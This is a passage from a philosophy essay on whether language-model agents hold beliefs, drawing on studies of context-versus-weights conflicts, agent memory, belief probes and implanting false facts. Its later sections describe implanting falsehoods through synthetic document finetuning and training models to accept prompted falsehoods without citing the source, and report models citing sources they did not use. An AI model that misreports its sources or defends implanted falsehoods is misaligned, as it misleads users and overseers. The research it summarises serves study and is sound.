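Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ascribe contradictory beliefs to Juliet, and they can likewise say that the agent believes both that the office is closed on Fridays and that it is open on Fridays. They cite independent evidence that people have contradictory beliefs.

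However, they explain contradictory beliefs by separate storage, and the scheduling agent's notes are all in one list, kept apart only by the search. Lewis's account covers this case because he allows that a body of information may be fragmented by how it is used as well as by how it is stored. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) also describes fragmentation in terms of use, as Elga and Rayo do.

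Schwitzgebel thinks this adds only confusion in Juliet's case. He would instead list the tasks in which the agent treats the office as closed and those in which it doesn't. On his theory, flatly contradictory belief is impossible because nobody can closely match the profiles of both someone who believes P and someone who believes not-P.

He also argues that representationalists shouldn't be so quick to accept contradictory beliefs. The early visual system contains representations that nobody believes, so having a representation isn't enough for belief. The major versions of the theory also require the representation to be integrated with the rest of the mind, and two contradictory representations may each be only partly integrated.

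"It believes both" is more useful for the agent than for Juliet, because there are two sentences to point to. It tells an engineer to look for two notes, whereas "in between" would also describe an agent with a single note and an unreliable search, which needs a different fix. But it doesn't tell a user whether the agent will book a Friday. For that, the user needs the kind of description Schwitzgebel recommends. His point about integration also matters here. If the June note affects only courier bookings, while the March note guides everything else, the June note looks more like a leftover record than one of two conflicting beliefs.

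The shifting view, which Rowbottom defends in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, holds that the agent's confidence changes when it switches between meetings and deliveries, so it never believes both conflicting claims at once. This view predicts the same bookings as the view that the agent believes both.

### When a note contradicts the weights

The model's training text may suggest that offices in Portugal are open on weekdays. This doesn't strictly contradict the Lisbon note, since a generalisation about offices allows exceptions. There would be a real contradiction if the agent also arranged visits to a famous museum in Lisbon that closes on Mondays according to the training text, but now closes on Tuesdays instead according to a recent note.

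*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on conflicts of this kind. It used 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a false statement. For an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, for example, the statement named David Nutter as the director. In one condition, the model received the statement and the question. In another, it first answered from its own knowledge and then received the false statement as a new source that disagreed. The study also ran 100 of the questions with an instruction to ignore the supplied document and answer from the model's own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" and "well known" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by Wikipedia page views.

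| Model | Statement alone: obscure | Statement alone: well known | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: well known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
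| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

A false sentence on its own nearly always overrode what a model had learned in training. Models gave the answer they had learned in training more often once they had committed to it, especially on well-known facts, and much more often when the instruction favoured that answer. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

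The test makes the context look stronger than it is. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false statement had no correct answer to displace. The effect of instructions is also less puzzling than it looks, because the instruction to the models to use their own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors, which gave them good reason to distrust it.

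Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a larger test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 30 per cent of the time for capitals, 58 per cent for countries' official languages and 7 per cent for company founders. The figure for founders was low partly because small models often didn't know the founder. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often.

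The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent in one of the older models, but lowered it in some others. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that no model has a stable policy for deciding between its context and its weights.

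Models may be particularly likely to resist a note about a museum's opening hours. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist a contradicting text most when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using a rough measure, the number of edits to an entry in the database Wikidata, but that test used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. If the result holds for opening hours, models may be most resistant to the notes that are most needed to override their weights.

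If the museum note is in the context and the agent still avoids Mondays and books visits on Tuesdays, a representationalist can say that the agent believes what the model learned in training. On this view, information in the weights plays the belief role. The note is a record that doesn't guide the agent's behavior, or at most a belief with a very narrow role if the agent repeats it when asked. This verdict is reasonable, but it places the belief somewhere in the weights, where nobody can simply look it up, rather than in the sentence anyone can read.

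A dispositionalist reaches the same verdict without examining the weights, provided the agent consistently treats Monday as the closing day in its answers, inferences and bookings. If the agent gives the new closing day when asked but books by the old one, it is in between believing and not believing that the day has changed.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle. A model that gives one capital in reply to a question and another after "Of course" has no stable disposition to give either. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* require stability, so the model has no belief\* on the matter. A representationalist can say that the model contains both answers and that the wording determines which one it gives. The results for Claude and GPT-5.5 support this, since the models nearly always answered in line with the false statement in the plain test but rarely did when told to use their own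 knowledge. Reading the statement had evidently not erased what they had learned.

Obeying an instruction is weak evidence for or against belief. A museum guide can tell visitors the hours in the new leaflet while thinking the leaflet is wrong. The agent's bookings are better evidence, as long as nobody has told it which source to use.

### The guard who wanted tea

An agent can act on a false belief for a long time. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, describes an agent that plays the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the program around the model. The program keeps the agent's recent actions in the context, replaces them with a summary every 100 turns, and compresses the summaries again every 1,000 turns. It also maintains a list of goals. The summaries and goals are therefore the agent's notes about anything but recent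 events.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. The model had learned about the remake in training. Several times it treated the TEA as necessary, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

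This error came from the weights, but the report explains how written text can keep such errors going. When false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries, which the report calls "context poisoning", the agent can take a very long time to recover. It may pursue impossible goals or repeat a statement that common sense should rule out. In one example, it proposed walking into a house and out again, hoping to make a guard move. A second copy of the model reviewed play every 25 turns and tried to point out mistakes, but it saw the same context as the player, and the report lists it as one source of the fixations.

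Suppose the agent's summary contained the sentence "The guard will let me pass if I bring him TEA." A representationalist has good reason to call that a belief. It is false, it combines with the goal of getting past the guard to produce a search, and it leads to further conclusions about where to look. An entry in the goal list such as "Find the TEA" works as a desire, and the search makes sense only if the agent has both the belief and the desire.

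The agent meets Stalnaker's definition of believing that the guard wants tea, because it is disposed to do what would get it past the guard if that were true. Its conduct also fits much of the wider stereotype, since it plans around the tea, looks for it in new places and tries to hand it over. It departs from the stereotype in one respect, because a sensible believer would have lost confidence sooner. But people also hold on to false beliefs despite evidence against them, and we don't usually conclude that they never had those beliefs.

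For a second run, the program instructed the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. This prevented several errors of the same kind but, according to the report, may also have deprived the agent of some useful knowledge.

### Notes that go wrong in the rewriting

An agent can also produce false notes from true information. The clearest example in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) involves 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without a memory. The model went through these puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions in front of it, and updated a file of general lessons after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only slightly more than half of them with its lessons in the context. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The correct solutions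 were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the decline.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped puzzles that had little in common and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the Lisbon case, dropping the condition would mean shortening "The office is closed on Fridays in August" to "The office is closed on Fridays." The agent would then turn down Friday meetings all year, although nobody had told it anything false.

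Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. When agents managed their own files in a test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without a memory, 80 with one, and 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, still above its score without a memory. Keeping plain records of past attempts often worked about as well as distilling lessons from them, and agents given the choice mostly kept the records. This is a reason to let memory stores accumulate records, even though some of those records will contradict each other.

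The results also bear on whether notes function as beliefs. GPT-5.4 could solve these puzzles, but its own notes interfered. The lessons it wrote in one go did no harm, so it seems to have failed because of the instructions in the faulty lessons, not because extra text in the context distracted it.

### Probabilities in place of sentences

A flat note such as "The guard wants TEA" gives an agent no reason to become less confident as its search fails. Suppose it had instead started with a probability of 0.9 that the TEA exists, in one of twenty equally likely places. After it had searched nineteen of them in vain, the probability should be

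$$\frac{0.9 \times \frac{1}{20}}{0.9 \times \frac{1}{20} + 0.1} \approx 0.31,$$

and after the twentieth it should be zero.

BeliefMem is an attempt to give agents notes of this kind. It can store several rival conclusions about the same matter, each with a number, and shows them to the model together. If new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports a conclusion whose number is $p$, the number becomes

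$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr).$$

If the conclusion that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays has a value of 0.8, and a colleague's message supports it with strength 0.5, the value rises to 0.9. But if the manager then mentions that the office is open on Fridays, the program cuts that value to 0.25, whatever it was before. The program adds the rival conclusion with a value between 0.7 and 0.9.

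If the rival enters at 0.8, the two values add up to 1.05, though the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives cannot sum to more than 1. Liao and colleagues accept this and describe the values as confidence scores that a language model supplies, not calibrated probabilities. Because the cut to 0.25 is fixed, one casual remark can also outweigh ten careful confirmations. In the earlier booking example, the agent should book a Friday whenever its probability that the office is closed is below one third, so an agent that treated the score as a probability would start booking Fridays after a single remark.

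BeliefMem still improved agents' performance. On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 29 per cent of the time with only the likeliest conclusion in memory, 52 per cent with all the rival conclusions but no numbers, and 60 per cent with the numbers as well. Most of that gain came from keeping the alternatives. On questions about long conversations, the corresponding scores were 23, 29 and 42, so most of the gain came from adding the numbers. When Liao and colleagues planted 102 false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept one conclusion about each matter.

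*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the probabilities in a separate module, which the agent can query for an object's location. The module returns a list of possible places with their probabilities, and rules places out as the agent searches them. In one household task, an agent had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without these probabilities, it used up its moves searching the fridge, shelves and drawers. With them, it tried the more likely places first and then looked in the garbage can.

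To test whether a good memory would have been enough, the researchers compared this module with one that recorded everything the agent had seen but contained no estimates about the rest. The version with probabilities consistently did better. But Kumar and colleagues had also given that version the game's rules about where objects can start, so some of its advantage may have come from extra knowledge rather than a better way of representing uncertainty. In another test, some hiding places were more likely than others. Agents that saw only the list of possible places eventually did about as well as agents that also saw the probabilities, but took longer.

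Engineers take their use of "belief" from the mathematics of decisions under incomplete information. There, a *belief state* is the probability of each possible state of the world $s$, given everything the agent has observed and done up to time $t$:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid o_{1:t},\ a_{1:t-1}).$$

The belief state $b_t$ defines what the agent's evidence supports. An agent could have an exact record of $b_t$ in a file and never use it, just as it could ignore a note that simply asserts something. So a belief state in the engineers' sense isn't automatically a belief in the dispositionalist or representationalist sense.

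For a representationalist, the entry "closed on Fridays, 0.8" is as much a candidate for belief as any other note, but it could be either of two beliefs. It could be a full belief about a probability, like a person's belief that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Or it could be a degree of belief that the office is closed, in which case the number itself has to affect the agent's choices in the right way. In BeliefMem the model receives the number as text, and models differ in how much such qualifications affect them, as Kwon found with the word "probably". For a dispositionalist, the agent has a degree of belief of 0.8 only if it takes risks that fit 0.8, whatever number is in the file.

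With Kumar and colleagues' module, it also matters whether the believer is the language model alone or the whole system. If it is the model alone, the module is a source of information, and the model forms a belief about the egg when it receives the module's answer. If it is the whole system, and the system regularly consults the module and searches the places it indicates, then the module's probabilities can be the system's own degrees of belief even before it consults the module about the egg.

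## Can an agent believe what it has never written down?

In Case E, nothing in the scheduling agent's memory store mentions Fridays in Lisbon, but it never books a Lisbon meeting on a Friday and suggests Thursday when someone proposes one. A colleague who noticed this would naturally say that the agent thinks the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, but the colleague would be wrong if every belief is a stored sentence.

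### Zebras, queens and planets

The same problem arises for people. In a 1978 passage that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote, Daniel Dennett told his readers that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, and guessed that this had never occurred to them before. They seem to have believed it all along, but it is hard to accept that each of them had stored a sentence about zebras and overcoats.

Dennett also described how the designer of one chess program complained that another program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a fair description of that program's play, and useful to an opponent, but no line of its code stated such a rule. The tendency came from the way its rules for choosing moves worked together.

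In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine. Do they also believe that there are fewer than 127, that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number, or that there are $-i^2e^0\sqrt{64}$ planets, which is a perverse way of writing eight? Such examples are endless, but an agent's memory can hold only finitely many sentences.

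The chess program differs from the other two examples. Dennett's readers would have agreed at once that zebras don't wear overcoats, and would have been surprised to see one that did. The chess program can't answer questions about queens, draw conclusions about them or change its play after reading a chess manual. On a definition like Stalnaker's, which looks only at how behaviour serves desires, it may still have the belief. On Schwitzgebel's theory, it matches so little of the stereotype for that belief that we would do better to say it has a habit.

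Case E could resemble either the readers or the program, depending on how it came about. Here are four possibilities:

- The store contains the note "The Lisbon team works Monday to Thursday."
- The store contains records of forty past meetings in Lisbon, none of them on a Friday, and the model continues the pattern.
- A developer trained the model on the company's old calendars, and the tendency is in the weights.
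- The agent avoids Friday meetings everywhere, because its training text suggested that people dislike them.

A request for a Friday slot in Madrid would reveal the last of these, which isn't a belief about Lisbon. Emptying the memory store and repeating the Lisbon requests would distinguish the first two from the third.

### Stored beliefs and derived ones

Representationalists' standard answer for the zebras also covers the note about the Lisbon team. They distinguish *core* beliefs, which a mind stores explicitly, from *tacit* beliefs, which it can quickly derive from the core ones. The agent's core belief is that the team works Monday to Thursday, and its belief that the office is closed on Fridays is tacit.

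Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people literally believe only what they have stored and can merely infer the rest. On this view, whether someone believes that there are fewer than 127 planets is an empirical question, which they would settle by timing the person's answers.

The strict answer gives odd results for an agent. Suppose the store contains "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays", and the program that tidies the store rewrites it overnight as "The Lisbon office is open Monday to Thursday only." On the strict answer, the agent has lost one belief and gained another, although nobody told it anything and it would pass the same seven tests as before. A strict representationalist can accept this, but hardly anyone who asks whether the agent believes the office is closed on Fridays wants to know which wording is stored.

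The more generous answer counts too much as belief. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, uses the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows the rule can swiftly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most such people don't seem to believe this until they do the sum. Under Audi's distinction, they are only disposed to believe it.

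"Swiftly" is even harder to define for a language agent, because a capable model can derive in seconds what would take a person an afternoon. If the agent's memory lists every meeting of the past year with its length, the agent could quickly work out how many hours the Lisbon office spent in meetings. But it would be strange to say the agent already believes the total.

The Friday closure differs from the total in how the agent uses it, not in speed. The agent takes the closure into account whenever it matters, without anyone raising it, whereas the total affects nothing until somebody asks. A representationalist could therefore say that a tacit belief is one that a system can derive from its stored beliefs *and* regularly relies on. I think that gives the right verdict in the first version of Case E, but it makes the distinction between beliefs and non-beliefs depend in large part on the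 agent's dispositions.

### The beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel thinks that the distinction between core and tacit beliefs is a symptom of a deeper mistake. His target is what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum, and he ascribes four commitments to it:

1. *Presence.* In standard cases, someone who believes P has a representation with the content P somewhere in the mind.
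2. *Discreteness.* In standard cases, that representation is either there or not there. It is never half-present, except briefly or rarely.
3. *Kinematics.* Rational action comes from beliefs and desires that interact causally in virtue of their specific contents, and rational inference comes from beliefs that interact in the same way.
4. *Specificity.* Each action or inference comes from the retrieval of specific stored representations, as opposed to other closely related ones.

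Suppose Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and some bottles in the usual place. If such beliefs about this one fridge can vary in nine respects, such as brand, place, price and number, and each respect has ten possible values, there are $10^9$ of them. Storing even one in a hundred would take ten million representations.

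According to Specificity, some definite subset of the billion got Cynthia off the couch. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls identifying that subset the Problem of Causal Specification. He thinks the problem has no solution, so he doesn't expect brain science to find one. "She believes there's beer in the fridge" is one good description of her state among many, and it would be absurd to correct it by saying that the real cause was a belief about Lucky Lager.

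### An architecture with countable beliefs

The picture Schwitzgebel finds implausible for a human head comes close to describing an agent's store. Anyone can count the notes, of which there may be a few hundred, and each is either in the file or not. When the agent acts, the program can log exactly which notes it retrieved for that request. Kinematics is less certain because it depends on what happens inside the model, but two notes do combine in the context to produce bookings that neither would produce alone.

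A correction that would be absurd about Cynthia can therefore make sense about the agent. Suppose a colleague says the agent booked Thursday because it has a note about Fridays. An engineer who reads the log could reply that the agent has no such note, and that the program retrieved the one about the team's working week.

Schwitzgebel also complains that the line between core and tacit beliefs has no practical importance and that nobody could realistically test for it in people. For example, slower answers about Lucky Lager than about beer might only reflect the time it takes to process the words. With an agent, someone can check by opening a file, and the result matters in practice. If the team starts working on Fridays, someone has to change the note about the working week. Adding a new note that the office is open on Fridays would leave the old one in place, and the agent could still infer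 from it that the office is closed.

Language agents fit the representationalist picture better than people do. This doesn't refute Schwitzgebel, who objected that representationalists commit themselves to a speculative architecture for human minds. A dispositionalist takes no position on architecture and can accept that some believers store sentences. Language agents also fit the representationalist picture well only up to the point where their notes enter the model.

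### Which note did the work?

A log can show that a note did not contribute to an agent's answer. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) models an agent whose answer depends on its store only through what the search returns. If the log shows that a note was outside such an agent's context, the note contributed nothing to that answer. No one can rule out the influence of a memory in Cynthia's head as definitely.

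But a log doesn't show whether a note was useless or just never retrieved. On two standard sets of questions about long conversations, Behnam and Wang could not estimate the effect of 54 and 67 per cent of the notes that the answers required, because the search never returned them. They propose reserving a few places in the context for notes picked at random, so that each one sometimes appears. This modestly improved their ability to tell required notes from the rest, from 0.54 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

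If a note reached the context, we can test whether it affected the reply by removing it. *ConMem* (2026) compares replies with and without a given memory. If the scheduling agent offers Thursday with the note and Friday without it, the note affected the agent's choice of day.

This breaks down when two notes can stand in for each other. Suppose the context contains both "The Lisbon team works Monday to Thursday" and "Nobody is in the Lisbon office on Fridays." Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still keeps the agent off Fridays, so the experiment gives neither note any credit. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove this for pairs of harmful notes, and the arithmetic is the same for helpful ones. Their solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Add the notes one at a time in every possible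 order, and average what each adds when it arrives. Here, whichever note comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When Yang and colleagues used this method to find and suppress harmful notes, agents recovered on 82.3 per cent of tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than with one-at-a-time removal. But giving each note half the credit, though fair, doesn't show what happened, so Cynthia's problem recurs here with two candidates instead of a billion. The model may have used one note and ignored the other on this occasion, or blended the two.

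An agent's report of which note it used doesn't establish that its answer came from that note. As *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains, a model that already has the answer can write it down, then look through the passages it received and cite one that fits. The citation is then "correct and unfaithful at the same time". In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the accompanying document supports this or is irrelevant. However, it reports that the answer came from the context when the document is supportive, and from its own knowledge when the document is irrelevant. The first report may be true, but the model evidently didn't need the document. According to earlier research described in *Cited but Unused* (2026), one small model produces citations and answers through parallel processes.

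The weights also contribute premises that appear in no log. The agent's step from "The Lisbon team works Monday to Thursday" to offering Thursday at ten depends on the premises that meetings require people, that a team which isn't working won't attend, and that Thursday counts as late in the week. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can tell from a model's internal states whether an answer rests on the context or on the weights. The classifier identifies the source, which the log doesn't, but it doesn't identify which of countless related propositions in the weights the answer relied on, or show that the weights contain separate propositions at all.

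### What would a belief in the weights look like?

In the third version of Case E, the developer trained the model on old calendars, and the memory store plays no role. A representationalist can still allow that the agent has a belief. The theory requires a representation, but this could be a pattern in the model's internal activity rather than a sentence in a file.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four standards for a pattern that the model uses to mark claims as true or false and that then affects its output.

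1. *Accuracy.* The pattern should mark mostly true claims as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise those beliefs couldn't help to explain its success.
2. *Coherence.* It should be roughly consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also treat rewordings alike and extend to combinations of claims.
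3. *Uniformity.* It should work the same way across subjects, so that one method of reading it serves for geography and medicine alike.
4. *Use.* The model should use it in deciding what to output.

The better a pattern meets each standard, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

The standards are a response to past failures. Researchers look for such patterns with *probes*, small separate programs that learn to classify a model's internal states. Some early probes sorted true claims from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy. But their training examples contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had learned to detect a property that correlated with truth in the original examples. Other properties could mislead a probe in the same way, such as whether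 a claim is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it.

Tests of coherence and use would be the most informative in Case E. Researchers could give the model the sentence "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" and see whether the pattern marks it as true and its negation as false. They could then alter the pattern and see whether the agent starts booking Fridays. If it did, the agent would have a representation of the closure that guides its bookings, even though no person or program had ever put the closure into words for it.

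### Inferring a belief from behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein examine a language model's internals because they doubt that its behaviour alone reveals stable beliefs, since it only outputs text and can't collect on a bet. More recent evidence is more favourable to dispositionalism. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts the rest.

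They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each of 500 cases of each kind, they put 16 different requests to the model. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that behind all 16 responses lay one degree of belief $z$, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a given decision rises with $z$. For decisions with a stated threshold $\tau$, the formula is

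$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\bigr], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ is a general lean towards acting, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold.

In the earlier booking example, the agent should decline a Friday if it assigns a probability above one third to the office being closed. With $\tau = 1/3$, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 3$, an agent with $z = 0.9$ would decline almost every time, one with $z = 0.4$ about 70 per cent of the time, and one with $z = 0.05$ almost never.

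Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from requests of one type and used it to predict responses to another type. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

For Case E, this suggests a test that doesn't require reading the memory store. A researcher could ask the agent in several ways how likely it is that someone will be in the Lisbon office next Friday, infer $z$ from the answers, and check whether $z$ predicts the bookings, courier deliveries and lunch orders. If it does, the agent behaves as though it had one opinion about Lisbon. If the agent avoids Friday meetings but puts the chance that the office is open at 95 per cent, its scheduling shows a tendency that its stated estimate doesn't reflect, like the chess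 program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

Smolin and Wilder tested models without a memory store and gave them the relevant facts of each case. They also found that a model's degree of belief can change as it reasons, so some of what they measured was specific to a particular run rather than true of the model in general.

### Beliefs that nobody stated

Training on calendars may produce more than a habit, even though no calendar contains the sentence "The office is closed on Fridays." Some evidence for this comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, they wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that they are incapable. Words that name the belief occurred in at most 1.2 per cent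 of the replies.

They trained ten models on these reactions, then gave them a questionnaire on other topics, such as how they cope with problems and explain events. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. Before training, the models picked each belief's reply 16.7 per cent of the time on average. Afterwards, they picked the trained belief's reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also said "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

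These models seem to have acquired something that underlies the reactions they were trained on, and it also affected their behavior on tasks outside the training. This goes well beyond the chess program's tendency to favor its queen. But even after training, the models chose the reply that fit the trained belief less than half the time, so they are better candidates for in-between believing than for full belief.

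The calendars also don't settle which belief a model might acquire. A year without Friday meetings could mean that the office is closed on Fridays or that staff keep Fridays free for quiet work. Either belief would keep the agent from booking Fridays, but only the belief that the office is closed would lead it to warn a courier that nobody will be there.

### Facts trained in on purpose

Researchers have also trained plainly stated falsehoods into models to see how deeply the models come to believe them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures depth in three ways. *Generality* is whether a model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. *Robustness* is whether the model holds to the claim under scrutiny and argument. The third measure is whether the model's internal representations of the claim resemble those of things it learned in ordinary training.

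They tested three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, to accept each of 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first method stated the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second edited specific weights directly. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

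One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how generally the model applied this fact, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models tended to use the fact whether it was in the prompt or they had been trained on the documents. Editing the weights directly mostly failed to produce this result.

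The two successful methods, prompting and training, gave different results when the researchers challenged the models' answers. They told the models to answer from first principles, had them criticise text that contained the falsehood, and set a second model to argue against it for four turns. Models that had only read the false fact in the prompt often gave it up, while trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. The exceptions were the most absurd facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law, for example, used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as an error when asked to find one. This is close to Schwitzgebel's in-between believing, in a case where the origin of the belief is known.

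The internal evidence is more mixed. Standard probes classified the falsehoods as true with both methods. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, and these detected most of the falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible ones from the document training: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before. Slocum and colleagues add that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief. For example, the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary text does, and a probe might detect that.

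### A trained-in fact and a note

A note may produce more than a shallow belief, even though it reaches the model as part of a prompt. These falsehoods mostly contradicted something in the weights, so a model under pressure had another answer to fall back on. The weights contain nothing about the Lisbon office, so an agent challenged about that note has no such alternative.

Robustness isn't always good in a belief either. When the Lisbon manager writes on a Friday that everyone is at their desks, the agent should become less confident. An agent that argued back and invented supporting details would score well on depth but badly on responding to evidence, which is also part of the belief role.

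In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) add another measure, counting a model as believing a fact from its prompt only if it acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, almost never passed. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always mentioned the source. Sutradhar and Roger then trained it on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with the relevant fact stated at the top of each document. The trained model passed 86 per cent of the time on simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, up from 9 per cent. When presented with counterarguments, it still abandoned a false fact more readily than models trained on that fact alone.

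Their measure suits their purpose, which is to make a model treat a false fact as part of its general knowledge, but it is too strict for notes. An agent that replies "According to my notes, Lisbon is closed on Fridays, so how about Thursday?" is like a person who believes something and remembers who told them. Mentioning the source counts against belief only if the agent does so to avoid committing to the claim, and its bookings are better evidence of that than its phrasing.

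Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's internal states. In the untrained model, these words surfaced much more strongly than usual when the prompt contained a false fact. Slocum and colleagues' standard probes, by contrast, classified facts from a prompt as true. The two studies used different models and instruments, and Slocum and colleagues' prompts were elaborate attempts to persuade, whereas Sutradhar and Roger's simply stated the fact. So whether a model inwardly accepts what it reads may depend a good deal on how the text presents it.

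Training a fact into the weights can also make a model less accurate about other things. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real places and companies from invented ones. A developer can stop the scheduling agent from believing that Lisbon is closed on Fridays by deleting a note, but only if the belief came from that note. If it came from a year of calendars, the developer has to write a note that contradicts it and hope that the model follows the note.
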